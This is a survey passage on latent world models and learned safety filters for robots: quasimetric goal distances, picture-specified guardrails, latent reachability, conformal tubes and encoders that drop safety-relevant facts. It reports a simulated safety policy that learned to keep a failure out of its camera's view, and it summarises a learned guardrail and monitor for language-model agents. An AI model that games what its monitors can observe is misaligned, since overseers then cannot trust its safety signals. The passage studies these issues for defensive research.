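A warehouse robot can push a crate off the loading dock in a second, but it can't lift the crate back up. Euclidean distance between embeddings is the same in both directions, so it assigns both trips the same cost. The minimum number of steps from one state to another is also never negative, and a detour never reduces it, but it depends on the direction of travel. A function with these properties is called a quasimetric.

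Arnez and Gomez-Villa (2026), in *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy*, argue that this makes the plain distance easy to misread, but not wrong. They interpret it as how much the agent prefers a state to others, a preference that is symmetric by construction, and not as an estimate of how many steps remain. They also show that if the SIGReg regulariser fully succeeds, the squared distance matches the preference term in active inference, a theory of agents that act to reduce surprise. With VICReg, some mismatch remains. These results are theorems about idealised training, and the paper leaves experiments to later work.

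Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, instead train a distance to estimate the steps. They keep the LeWorldModel design and add a small network that computes

$$d(z_s, z_g) = \lVert \phi(z_s) - \phi(z_g) \rVert + \max_k \max\bigl(0,\; \psi_k(z_s) - \psi_k(z_g)\bigr).$$

$\phi$ and $\psi$ are learned functions of the embedding. The first term is an ordinary distance, and the second can differ with direction. For the crate, if $\phi$ differs by 1 between dock and ground, and a single $\psi$ is 0 on the dock and 10 on the ground, then moving down has cost 1 and moving up has cost 11.

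The training signal comes from recordings without rewards. If frame $j$ comes after frame $i$ in the same recording, the network should output $j - i$. This is an upper limit on the number of steps needed, because the recorded agent may have taken more than necessary. A second term pushes the distance between frames from different recordings above a margin, which is sometimes a mistake because two recordings can pass through the same states. A third term trains the predictor on five-step rollouts to match the planner's horizon.

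The learned distance tracks time better than the plain one, but the planner did better with the plain distance. Bai and Xiong trained three models on Push-T and compared the rank order of distances with the rank order of time gaps on 1,000 held-out pairs per model. The correlation was 0.914 for the learned distance and 0.785 for the plain one. On one trained model, with the same 50 episodes and ten random seeds, the planner succeeded in 86.0 per cent of episodes with the plain distance, 69.0 per cent with the learned one and 83.4 per cent with a blend of the two.

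They also removed parts of the method one at a time, with three seeds per variant and, as before, 50 episodes. The table gives mean success rates on Push-T in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Training variant | Planning with learned distance | Planning with plain distance | Planning with a blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.3 ± 3.1 | 85.3 ± 4.2 | 82.7 ± 6.4 |
| Learned distance made symmetric | 55.3 ± 5.0 | 57.3 ± 4.2 | 56.7 ± 4.2 |
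| No term for pairs from different recordings | 68.7 ± 3.1 | 77.3 ± 4.2 | 72.0 ± 3.5 |
| No five-step prediction term | 56.7 ± 3.1 | 60.0 ± 3.5 | 62.0 ± 3.5 |

With only three seeds and each episode worth two points, the small gaps mean little. The second row is surprising because forcing the learned distance to be symmetric lowered the success of plain-distance planning by 28 points, although that planner never uses the learned distance. The form of the extra network must have changed the embedding during training. An auxiliary training term can therefore change what a distance cost measures even when its formula stays the same.

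The learned distance seems to lose on this task because counting steps gets the dot to the block but misses the fine differences in position and angle that matter for the last adjustments. In the logs, averaged over three seeds, the learned distance failed after the dot had touched the block in 14.3 of 50 episodes, against 6.0 for the plain distance. Switching from the learned to the plain distance near the block gave a success rate of 77.6 per cent, still below that of the plain distance alone.

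In navigation the learned distance did slightly better, succeeding in 100 per cent of episodes against 99.0 in Two-Room and 97.0 against 95.0 in Reacher, where an arm has to reach a target. Bai and Xiong therefore choose the cost by type of task. In Reacher, the choice of which states to score mattered at least as much. In a single-run comparison, the learned distance succeeded in 74 per cent of episodes when the planner scored only the final state and in 96 per cent when it mixed in the average over the whole trajectory.

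The ten seeds vary only the planner's random sampling, so they don't measure how much retraining the model would change success. The gain over LeWorldModel on Push-T, 86.0 against 83.6, is also within the spread. The clear improvement is on the cube task, from 68.0 to 82.2, where the planner used the plain distance.

### A guardrail from a picture

A picture can specify a state to avoid, just as it can specify a goal. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in a latent safety filter, a learned monitor that overrides an action when failure would otherwise become unavoidable. Earlier filters of this kind used a classifier trained on one fixed type of failure, whereas AnySafe lets the user supply a new picture of what to avoid while the robot is in use.

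The obvious measure would be the similarity between the robot's current embedding and the embedding of the forbidden picture. Agrawal and colleagues use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way. On raw embeddings this worked badly, so they train a small network, the projector, to map embeddings into a space where similarity follows a score they choose. In their simulated test, a car drives at constant speed and can only steer, and the score falls with the distance between the car's true positions in two images. For state $z$ and forbidden picture $z_c$, the margin is

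$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\,\mathrm{sim}(\tilde z, \tilde z_c),$$

where the tilde marks projected embeddings. A state counts as a failure if its margin is at or below a threshold $\delta$.

They set $\delta$ by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to choose a threshold with a given error rate. For the car, they collect pairs of images whose positions lie within half a metre of each other, compute the margin for each pair and sort the results. With 99 pairs and a permitted miss rate of 10 per cent, $\delta$ is the 90th smallest value. If that value is −0.8, any state with a similarity of 0.8 or more counts as a failure. For new pairs that resemble the collected ones, this threshold catches at least 90 per cent of true failures. A lower permitted miss rate gives a larger forbidden region.

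The threshold only detects when the car is already in a forbidden state, but the car needs a warning before it enters one. So the method also trains a value function inside the world model's imagination, using random training images as the forbidden picture. The value function estimates the smallest margin the car will reach from a given state if it does its best to stay away. At run time, the filter checks the value of the state that the next action would lead to. If that value is above $\delta$, the action goes ahead, and otherwise an avoidance policy takes over.

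Agrawal and colleagues tested the car with 50 forbidden pictures and compared the filter's judgements with a near-exact calculation. Averaged over safe and unsafe states, the filter's accuracy was 94.2 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent without the projector. They also ran the avoidance policy from 250 states from which a collision was avoidable. It stayed out of the forbidden region in 92.4 per cent of runs, compared with 83.6 per cent without the projector. A filter trained for a single fixed region managed 90.8 per cent, so handling different regions did not measurably reduce safety. A filter that received the car's true position and heading reached 98.8 per cent.

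In a hardware test of AnySafe, a person steered a robot arm to sweep small objects across a table, and a picture of objects in one region marked that region as forbidden. Over 30 replayed sweeps, the objects came within the threshold distance of that region less than 2 per cent of the time. When the picture showed a region between two that earlier filters had learned, AnySafe recognised it as unsafe, but none of the three fixed filters did.

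The conformal guarantee applies to the similarity score, not to the value function, and Agrawal and colleagues assume that the value function's errors are small. They also state that the method covers only pictures like those in the world model's training data. The guardrail depends on training labels as well as on the forbidden picture. In the hardware test, the projector learned from 300 trajectories labelled with the objects' positions in the image, so a forbidden picture rules out the object positions it shows, not its lighting or the arm's posture.

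### Rules that a distance leaves out

A goal distance applies only to the end of a plan, so it can't require the plan to avoid something throughout. A plan that passes a person at full speed and one that waits for her get the same cost if both end at the shelf. AnySafe handles this with a value function that keeps the smallest margin along the whole trajectory, and it uses the distance only to specify the forbidden state.

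A distance between embeddings can't express a rule about the past if the encoder sees only one frame at a time. Suppose the robot may not enter the cold store after an alarm until someone resets the alarm. The doorway looks identical before and after the reset, so both situations get the same embedding and the same distance to any picture's embedding. An encoder with memory could distinguish them, but only if its training taught it to retain information about the alarm.

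A rule that covers any person is harder to write this way, because one picture shows one person in one place. Suppose the robot is at $r$ and a person is at $p$ along a ten-metre aisle, the embedding is $(r, p)$, and any gap under one metre is forbidden. The forbidden picture shows both at 5 metres, so its embedding is (5, 5). The state (2, 2) is also a collision, and it lies 4.2 from the picture. The state (5, 1) is safe, with four metres between robot and person, but it lies only 4.0 from the picture. Any threshold wide enough to forbid (2, 2) therefore also forbids (5, 1). Eleven pictures, one for each metre from 0 to 10, would roughly cover this aisle, but the number multiplies with a second person, a two-dimensional floor, and different clothes and postures. If the projector instead learned to score states by the gap between robot and person, a single picture would be enough. Someone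 would then have to label the gap in thousands of images, and the guardrail would depend more on those labels than on the picture.

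## How can a guardrail be built from labels or decoded physical quantities?

A guardrail that already depends on labels doesn't need a picture of the forbidden state. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A spill is easy to recognise, but nobody can write a formula for it in terms of pixels, and no ordinary sensor reports it. The researchers labelled the recorded images that showed a spill and trained a small network to recognise spills from the embedding.

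### From labels to a warning

This network, the failure classifier, turns an embedding into a single number, the margin $\ell(z)$, which should be positive for safe states and negative for failures. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underset{\text{safe}}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\max(0,\ \delta - \ell(z)) \;+\; \underset{\text{failed}}{\mathrm{mean}}\,\max(0,\ \delta + \ell(z)).$$

With $\delta = 1$, a safe image with a margin of 0.4 contributes 0.6 to the loss, a failed image with the same margin contributes 1.4, and a safe image with a margin of 2 contributes nothing. If $\delta$ were 0, a network could reach zero loss by giving every image a margin of 0.

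Like AnySafe's similarity threshold, the margin detects only a failure that has already happened. An arm that has yanked the bottom of the bag upwards may be bound to spill before a single sweet has fallen. To detect such states, Nakamura and colleagues borrow from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out from which states a failure is unavoidable. They define a safety value

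$$V(z) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V\bigl(\mathrm{Pred}(z,a)\bigr)\Bigr\},$$

which, like AnySafe's value function, is the worst margin that the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can.

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving towards the edge of the loading dock. Its state is its distance to the edge and its speed, and the margin is the distance. Each second, it can cut its speed by at most 1 metre per second, and it travels at the new speed for that second. At 2 metres from the edge and 3 metres per second, the margin is 2, but the robot can't stop in time. Braking as hard as possible leads to (0, 2), (−1, 1) and (−1, 0), so it stops a metre past the edge. Working backwards, $V$ is −1 in the last state and therefore −1 in all the earlier ones. From 4 metres at the same speed, braking leads to (2, 2), (1, 1) and (1, 0), and $V$ is 1.

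An embedding of several hundred numbers is too large to tabulate $V$ over, so Nakamura and colleagues approximate it with reinforcement learning. The trial and error takes place in the world model's predictions, so the arm does not have to spill more sweets to learn $V$. The same training produces a safety policy, which picks the action with the highest value. As in AnySafe, the safety policy takes over at run time unless $V$ at the predicted next embedding is above a threshold. In theory the threshold could be zero, but they used 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on the real arm to leave room for errors and delays.

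### Three tests

The classifier was trained together with the encoder and predictor in the two simulations, but for the real arm it was trained afterwards on fixed embeddings.

Nakamura and colleagues first simulated a steering-only car like AnySafe's, with one round obstacle, and compared the filter's classifications with a near-exact calculation. They trained on 2,000 recordings of random steering, with labels from the simulator. The filter had an F1 score of 0.984, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.987 for a filter given the car's true position and heading. Starting from 250 states in which a collision was avoidable, the safety policy avoided it in 240, compared with 246 for the filter given the true state. They also trained a world model on recordings without any right turns. The resulting filter erred on the side of caution, classing states as unsafe if only a right turn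 could prevent a collision.

In the second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks, so a rule against contact would have been useless. In one failed 28-step sequence, $V$ turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected the failure only at the last step, when they had fallen.

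The arm's policy was trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, but it still toppled one in 36 per cent of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20 per cent and raised successful lifts from 64 to 80 per cent. A rival filter, which estimated the risk of a violation instead of the worst margin, was very sensitive to its threshold. Tightening the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 cut violations only from 28 to 22 per cent but raised unfinished runs from 4 to 70 per cent.

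For the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues collected 1,300 recordings, 150 of them with deliberate spills, and labelled the images by hand. They used the frozen DINOv2 network as the encoder. They then tested the filter on a weak policy trained on demonstrations of a bad grip. This policy spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, losing only one Skittle in 3 of those 4. A strong policy spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

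When the team replayed a known bad lift, the filter prevented spills from Skittles bags in new colours and on a black tablecloth, but not from bags of classic or peanut M&M's. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that DINOv2 gives the different bags similar embeddings, but that the predictor has not learned how a stiffer, more papery bag moves. If so, the labels carried over to the new bags but the predictions did not. They also note that the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, so the training data had to include spills.

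Only the recursion for $V$ and the threshold are hardwired in this guardrail, and neither refers to sweets. People supply that meaning by labelling the images, and everything else between the camera and the filter's decision is learned. A new rule needs new labels and a new value function, unless the filter takes its constraint from a picture at run time, as in the work of Agrawal and colleagues.

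### What a yes or no leaves open

Labeling how close each image is to a spill would be more informative, but *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) points out that people find this much harder than marking whether there is a spill. With only yes-or-no labels, the margin tends to stay high until the edge of failure and then drop suddenly. $V$ can have the same sudden drop, so nearly every action looks equally safe until just before failure.

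They prove a bound on the steepest slope of the value, $L_V$, in terms of the steepest slope of the margin, $L_\ell$:

$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}.$$

$\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives less weight to distant failures, and $L_f$ measures how fast two nearby states can move apart in one step. The theorem requires $\gamma L_f < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L_f = 1.05$, the value can be at most 1.8 times as steep as the margin, so a gently sloped margin guarantees a gently sloped value. A steep margin did produce a steep value in the paper's car simulation, but the theorem does not show that it must.

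Their remedy uses the same labels but adds a penalty for steepness to the classifier's training. They also train $V$ on the actions that the task policy would choose, not just on those of the safety policy. With a smoother $V$, the filter can correct an action slightly instead of switching to the safety policy. It picks the action closest to the proposed one that keeps the value above about a fixed fraction of its current level, such as 0.8. On a real arm lifting a bag, 80 per cent of runs finished the task safely, compared with 38 per cent with the switching filter.

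However, the labels determine only where the margin crosses zero. Its size elsewhere depends on the steepness penalty and the training data, not on a judgement of how bad a near-spill is. This matters little if the margin is a strict constraint, but if it were added to a task cost, its size would set another tradeoff that nobody chose, between avoiding spills and doing the task.

### Where the labels enter the system

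A classifier trained after the encoder can't work if the embedding has lost the information it needs. Training the two together lets the labels influence what the embedding retains. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a classifier whose loss is backpropagated through the whole world model for this reason.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares both arrangements with a third, which trains a separate encoder on the safety labels alone. The planner still uses the world model's embedding, while the filter checks each action with the separate encoder. This encoder resembles the second perception system that Byrnes attributes to brains, except that it learns from labels.

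They compare the embeddings by grouping recorded actions into cells, each holding similar actions taken from similar embeddings. The overlap is the share of safe actions that are in a cell with at least one dangerous action. If 50 of 200 safe actions are in such cells, the overlap is 25 per cent, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must block those 50 to block every recorded dangerous action. In a visual navigation task, the separate encoder had the lowest overlap of the three. Its filter also blocked the fewest safe actions, and the planner reached the most goals with that filter.

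All three filters set their thresholds by conformal calibration, as AnySafe does, with the same permitted error rate. This limits the probability that a dangerous action gets through, however good the classifier is. But as Mootz and colleagues note, a poor classifier will typically meet the limit by blocking more safe actions. A certified miss rate is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned the right concept, and the number of safe actions it blocks is better evidence.

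### A formula that only trains the guardrail

People don't have to label failures if a simulator can calculate them. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the same safety value to agents built on language models. In one test, an agent edits a shopping cart for a user with a $50 budget. The margin is the budget minus the cart total, so a $62 cart has a margin of −12. In another, an agent steers a simulated vehicle from a text description of the scene, and the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. Both margins depend on what happens in the world, not on the agent's words.

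The agent's latent state $z$ encodes its recent observations and actions, all in text. Pandya and colleagues define the safe set as

$$\Omega^* = \{\, z_0 : \text{some policy keeps } \mathcal{D}(z_t) \notin \mathcal{F} \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \,\},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of failures in the world and $\mathcal{D}$ maps a latent state to the world state that it represents. The definition takes grounding for granted, since $\mathcal{D}$ is the link between the embedding and the facts. They add in a footnote that one latent state may fit several world states, in which case all of these would have to be safe.

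Their training method never has to compute $\mathcal{D}$. The simulator calculates the margin from the true state after every action, and a small language model learns from these margins to estimate the safety value of each possible output. The model also learns to propose a recovery action, because merely refusing to act can be dangerous in a moving car. The margin formula is not needed after training. LeCun's critic similarly learns from a fixed signal.

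In the driving test, the guardrail reached the goal safely in 77.3 per cent of runs, compared with 85.2 per cent for a guardrail with access to the true state. The best of five general-purpose language models, prompted to do the same job without further training, reached 39.5 per cent. The guardrail's predictions of recovery were too optimistic: it flagged only 56 per cent of the actions from which its recovery policy would fail to save the car. On the shopping task, it succeeded with 7 of 8 starting carts, the same as GPT-4o without further training, but 8 carts are too few to distinguish between good methods.

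Pandya and colleagues also built a monitor that predicted only whether the very next action would cause a failure. It made little difference even with a good recovery policy, because its alarms came too late for recovery. The classifier and $V$ differ in the same way in the toppling blocks example.

The hardwired formula is used only for training here, and its author gives it meaning through the simulator. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks have no reliable simulator of outcomes. A simulator can easily compute a cart total, but it would need a learned judge to detect that an agent had misled its user.

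### Decoding positions and checking them by formula

A handwritten constraint can also stay in use at run time if something recovers the physical quantities it needs. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated parking with an overhead camera. The vehicle must not hit anything or leave the workspace, and a tractor with a trailer must not jackknife (fold too far at the hitch). These rules are formulas about positions and angles, so the system decodes those from the embedding.

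1. Freeze. LeWorldModel, the small encoder and predictor from the experiments on goal images, trains on recorded driving without any safety labels. Its parameters then stay fixed.
2. Read out the motion. A small network turns the predicted embeddings into positions and headings relative to the vehicle's present pose. It trains on true positions from the simulator.
3. Decode the unsafe region. A second network takes the encoder's features for separate patches of the current image and marks which parts of the scene are off limits. Its training penalises a missed hazard more heavily than a false alarm.
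4. Widen. The system surrounds each predicted position with a margin of error, the conformal tube.
5. Check. The formulas must hold for every position in the tube, including the worst one.
6. Keep a way to stop. The shield accepts the first action of a plan only if the vehicle could then brake to a halt without breaking a rule, then tests the first two, and so on. At the first rejection, it keeps the last accepted part of the plan and completes it with the stopping manoeuvre.

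The planner applies the shield to each of its several hundred candidate plans, and again to the final plan, a weighted average of the candidates. The second check is necessary because an average of safe plans can be unsafe. If one plan passes a parked car on the left and another on the right, their average may drive into it.

### How wide the tube has to be

The tube's width comes from recorded runs held out from training. For each run, Kim and colleagues compare the predicted motion with what actually happened, divide each error by a typical scale for that quantity at that point in the plan, and take the largest result as the run's score. If the worst position error is 0.1 metres on a scale of 0.25 metres, and the worst heading error is 3 degrees on a scale of 4 degrees, the ratios are 0.4 and 0.75, so the score is 0.75.

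Suppose there are 99 calibration runs and the designers allow an error rate of 5 per cent. They sort the scores, as for AnySafe's threshold, and take the one at position

$$\lceil (99+1)(1-0.05) \rceil = 95,$$

the 95th smallest. If that score is 1.2, every scale gets multiplied by 1.2 to give the half-width of the tube, so a scale of 0.3 metres becomes 0.36 metres on either side. A plan that passes 0.5 metres from a wall is acceptable, with 0.14 metres to spare. One that passes 0.3 metres from it fails the check, although its predicted path never touches the wall.

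The rule works because a new run, added to the 99, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 95 per cent chance of landing in one of the lowest 95, in which case its whole path stays inside the tube. This holds however bad the readout is, but a bad readout has large errors on the calibration runs, which make the tube so wide that the planner can hardly move. The argument does assume that the new run is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that nothing systematic distinguishes them. The rule also needs at least 19 calibration runs. With 18, it would use the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the tube would be infinitely wide. Kim and colleagues used 1,000 runs.

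The tube is especially useful for trailers, because a heading error of 6 degrees moves the rear end of a six-metre trailer by about 0.6 metres, even if the vehicle appears to be going nearly straight.

### The parking results

Kim and colleagues tested 96 parking scenarios in each of three settings: a car and a tractor-trailer in a simple simulator, and a car in a photorealistic reconstruction of a real parking lot. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which the vehicle parked without breaking a rule.

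| Method | Car | Tractor-trailer | Photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to a goal picture (LeWorldModel) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Clearance readout used as a penalty | 29.2 | 35.4 | 57.3 |
| Decoded motion, no shield | 75.0 | 60.4 | 84.4 |
| Shield without the tube | 78.1 | 72.9 | 97.9 |
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4 | 82.3 | 99.0 |

The tractor-trailer broke a rule in 34.4 per cent of scenarios without the shield and in none with the full system. The other 17.7 per cent ended safely but without successful parking. Removing the tube brought violations back in both simple settings. Zero violations in 96 scenarios is a good result but not proof, since a system with a true violation rate of 3 per cent would still have none about one time in twenty. The full system had no violations across all 288 scenarios.

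The second row shows the more obvious design, in which a readout estimates the clearance to the nearest obstacle and a negative estimate adds a large penalty to the plan's cost. With this design, the tractor-trailer broke a rule in 41.7 per cent of scenarios. Decoding the motion without a shield lowered this only to 34.4 per cent, so most of the safety gain came from the shield, and decoding mainly helped with the parking itself. The first row shows that distance between embeddings works poorly over longer trips. In a separate test, the same method succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of cases when the goal was about a metre away, but in a third or fewer at 2.4 metres.

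For a single plan executed without replanning, Kim and colleagues prove that the vehicle will obey the rules with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The proof covers only the ends of the action blocks, which are 0.2 seconds apart, and the vehicle can travel up to 30 centimetres in that time. It also assumes a valid stopping manoeuvre at the start and hazards that don't move, which is more realistic for parked cars than for pedestrians. Most importantly, the tube accounts for errors in the predicted motion but not in the decoded unsafe region, so if the second network misses a bollard, a plan that hits it can still satisfy the formulas.

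Exchangeability is also doubtful. The calibration runs used actions recorded from experts and controllers, but at run time an optimiser produces the plans and can favour those with unusual errors. Kim and colleagues say that the guarantee does not hold simultaneously for all the candidates the planner examines.

In JEPA-Shield, the formulas and the stopping manoeuvre are hardwired, while the encoder, predictor and two readouts are learned. The jackknifing formula always means the same thing because it is about an angle. Simulator labels for more than 12,000 episodes in each setting link the embedding to the positions. Kim and colleagues give the planner the tractor-trailer's current hitch angle directly instead of relying on the embedding, arguing that inexpensive sensors can measure it.

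*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) applies the same kind of calibration one step earlier, to errors in the predicted embedding instead of the decoded position. This gives an ellipsoid in the embedding space that should contain the true next embedding. The method also requires plans to stay in the region that contains most of the calibration embeddings, to keep the planner out of situations unlike those in the data. This guarantee, too, depends on errors during use being exchangeable with the calibration errors.

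### A shield with nothing learned in it

JEPA-Shield's formulas are fixed, but their inputs come from learned readouts. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a shield that uses no learned inputs. A world model predicts the progress and collision risk of each candidate action and ranks the candidates by those predictions. The shield then applies eight handwritten checks to decide which candidates are allowed. Zhong, Liu and Wang built the system at a robotics company and tested it only in simulation.

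The checks cover collisions with mapped obstacles, joint positions, speed and acceleration, stability, slopes and steps, stopping distance, contact between the robot's own parts, and forbidden areas. They use the robot's measurements and a map of occupied space, and the world model can't override them. If no candidate passes, the robot brakes. It can then back up to the last state that had an allowed action, search again with more candidates, or ask a person to take over.

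Zhong and colleagues don't simply add a large collision penalty to the ranking, because a model that badly underestimates a risk can still rank the dangerous action first, however large the penalty. The warehouse robot's guardrail failed in a similar way when its weight was below 1.2, but a larger weight solved the problem because the predictions were correct.

Zhong and colleagues tested each part of the system in 600 simulated episodes of handling objects. The robot's original policy succeeded in 54 per cent of episodes and collided in 18 per cent. The shield alone gave 55 per cent success and 4 per cent collisions, the ranking alone gave 59 and 9 per cent, and the two together gave 62 and 3 per cent. The gain in success from using both is statistically significant compared with the shield alone but not compared with the ranking alone, as they acknowledge. Most of the reduction in collisions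 thus came from the handwritten shield.

They also trained the risk scores to be calibrated, so that about 70 per cent of actions with a score of 0.7 would end in a collision. Leaving out this training hardly changed how well the scores ranked the actions, but it raised the average gap between predicted and actual risk from 0.04 to 0.14. Good ranking is therefore no evidence that a threshold of 0.7 corresponds to a 70 per cent risk of collision.

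The guarantee does not depend on the world model, and retraining the model cannot change the eight checks. The checks take their meaning from the engineers' specification of the robot and their map from its sensors. Zhong and colleagues prove only that every action the shield allows has passed the checks. The full system still collided in 3 per cent of episodes, and a version that chose at random among the allowed candidates collided in 7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues also list hazards that the checks don't cover, such as a transparent obstacle that the depth sensor misses, or a person who steps into the robot's path after the check.

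The checks are also limited in what they cover. None of the eight would stop an arm from emptying a bag of sweets onto the table, because no joint limit or collision rule covers the contents of a bag. The obstacle map, like the warehouse robot's rangefinder, also doesn't distinguish people from pallets. An engineer could make the robot move near every obstacle at a speed low enough for people, which would be safe but slow. Applying that limit only near people would require putting a learned recogniser back into the shield.

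## What if the embedding leaves out what the guardrail is about?

A robot can slow down for people and not for pallets only if its embedding differs between the two. Suppose the embedding holds just the distance to the nearest object and the robot's speed, so that a person 2 metres ahead and a pallet 2 metres ahead both come out as (2, 1.5). The guardrail $\max(0, v - d/2)$ then costs 0.5 in both cases, which is right for the person and needlessly strict for the pallet. No cleverer formula would help, because a function returns one output for one input:

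$$\mathrm{Enc}(x) = \mathrm{Enc}(x') \;\Rightarrow\; G(\mathrm{Enc}(x)) = G(\mathrm{Enc}(x')) \quad \text{for every function } G.$$

If two situations have the same embedding, $G$ gives them the same value, whether $G$ is a handwritten cost, a trained classifier or a safety value. The world model also makes the same predictions for both under any given plan, since it starts from the same embedding. If only one of the situations is dangerous, every $G$ is wrong about at least one of them.

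Mootz and colleagues use this argument in their work on the safe actions that a filter has to block. They distinguish two ways that different situations can get the same embedding. If the observations are identical, no encoder can separate the situations. If the observations differ but the encoder drops the difference, another encoder with the same input could keep it.

### Facts the camera does not record

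*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* tests the case of identical observations on a robot arm. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to keep the wax below 72°C. An infrared camera measured the temperature and supplied the failure labels, while a colour camera showed at most that some of the wax had melted. The researchers recorded 180 lifts of the pan and trained two latent safety filters, one with both cameras and one with the colour camera alone. The task policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to intervene. In 20 trials, the filter with both cameras lifted the pan every time, while the colour-only filter failed to in 85 per cent of them.

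In the other task, the arm made a pouring motion with an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. The colour camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. In 50 runs with a full bottle, the colour-only world model put the chance of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the action sequences that then caused one. A model that also received signals from a touch sensor in the gripper underestimated the risk in this way once. The researchers call the wax problem an estimation gap, because the embedding doesn't reveal whether the state is unsafe now, and the rice problem a prediction gap, because the embedding reveals a failure only once it has happened.

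To find estimation gaps before a robot goes into use, they estimate the share of the uncertainty about the safety label that an observation removes,

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)},$$

where $Y$ is the label, $X$ the observation, $H(Y)$ the uncertainty about the label and $I(Y;X)$ the part of it that the observation resolves. Accuracy is a poorer guide. If 15 per cent of images are unsafe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is 85 per cent accurate and removes no uncertainty at all. For the wax, the colour images scored 0.22 and the infrared images 0.80, although classifiers trained on them had accuracies of 87 and 97 per cent. For the rice, the colour images scored 0.96, since they show a spill once it is on the plate. So a high score doesn't rule out a prediction gap.

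A small simulation from the same study is more worrying, because the safety filter learned behaviour that kept the failure out of view. A vehicle heats up inside a hot zone, but the colour image shows the damage only after the vehicle leaves. The safety policy that used only colour images learned to stay in the zone and overheat there. When it also had infrared images, the policy accelerated out of the zone in time.

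An embedding can also leave out velocity. A still image shows where a forklift is but not whether it is moving, so an encoder that processes one frame at a time gives the same embedding to a parked forklift and an approaching one in the same position. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) formalizes this case and claims that every next-frame JEPA world model known to its authors encodes single frames. The gap is easy to close by giving the encoder two frames at once or defining the guardrail over two successive embeddings.

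### Facts the encoder drops

An encoder can also discard information that the camera records. JEPA training rewards embeddings that are easy to predict, and its objective does not distinguish harmless details from dangerous ones.

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, work out which facts survive. They show that an ideally trained encoder keeps, among the sets of facts $S$ that fill its limited capacity, the set whose present values carry the most information about its own next values:

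$$S^\star = \arg\max_S \; I\bigl(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\bigr),$$

where $Y_t(S)$ stands for the values of the facts at time $t$. Their example is a traffic light that changes at random and a cyclist who obeys it. Suppose the embedding has room for two yes-or-no facts. The light now determines whether the cyclist rides next, and nothing predicts the next light, so the pair carries one bit about its own future. Two facts that vary between recordings but never within one, such as the type of floor and the colour of the shelves, carry two bits. The encoder keeps the floor and the shelves. If the only competitors were two random flickers that predict nothing, it would keep the light and the cyclist.

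When Levy and colleagues trained small JEPAs on artificial image sequences, an unpredictable feature did become easier to recover from the embedding as it became more useful for predicting other features. They also use the rule to explain why another group's earlier model of the video game Pong encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the fast-moving ball. A guardrail about a ball, or about a child running between shelves, would be unreliable with an encoder like that.

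Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* that the standard training recipe can lose information essential for control. They consider systems in which some quantity grows unless the controller keeps correcting it, as the tilt of a balanced pole does. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, one that grows by 10 per cent at each step and one that halves. If the encoder outputs only the shrinking number, suitably rescaled, the next embedding can be predicted perfectly. If that number also has a bell-shaped distribution in the data, the embedding has exactly the distribution targeted by SIGReg, the regulariser in LeWorldModel. Both parts of the training loss are then at their minimum, even though the encoder has discarded the growing number, which passes 100 after 49 steps if it starts at 1.

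The proof shows only that this can happen. In a simulated pole-balancing task, Toso and colleagues built a standard feedback controller from the learned model, and it failed in all ten trials when the model had been trained with SIGReg. When the model had to reconstruct the robot's actions from its embeddings instead, the controller succeeded in all ten. But a planner that searched for actions with the cross-entropy method succeeded in all ten trials with either model, so the SIGReg embeddings still held some information about the pole. The difference was clearer with a simulated walking robot, which covered less than a metre on average with the two SIGReg models and 9.15 metres with action reconstruction, compared with 14.43 for a planner that used the true simulator.

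In a simulation by Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, a robot-controlled ball has to reach a target without touching a second ball that bounces around by itself. They trained LeWorldModel on it and compared distances between embeddings with distances between ball positions. The correlation was 0.40 for the bouncing ball and about zero for the controlled one. The embedding was varied enough to satisfy SIGReg, but its distances ignored the only ball that the planner could move. Zhu and colleagues call such an encoder lazy. (A correlation of distances is a weaker test than a readout, so the controlled ball's position may still have been in there somewhere.)

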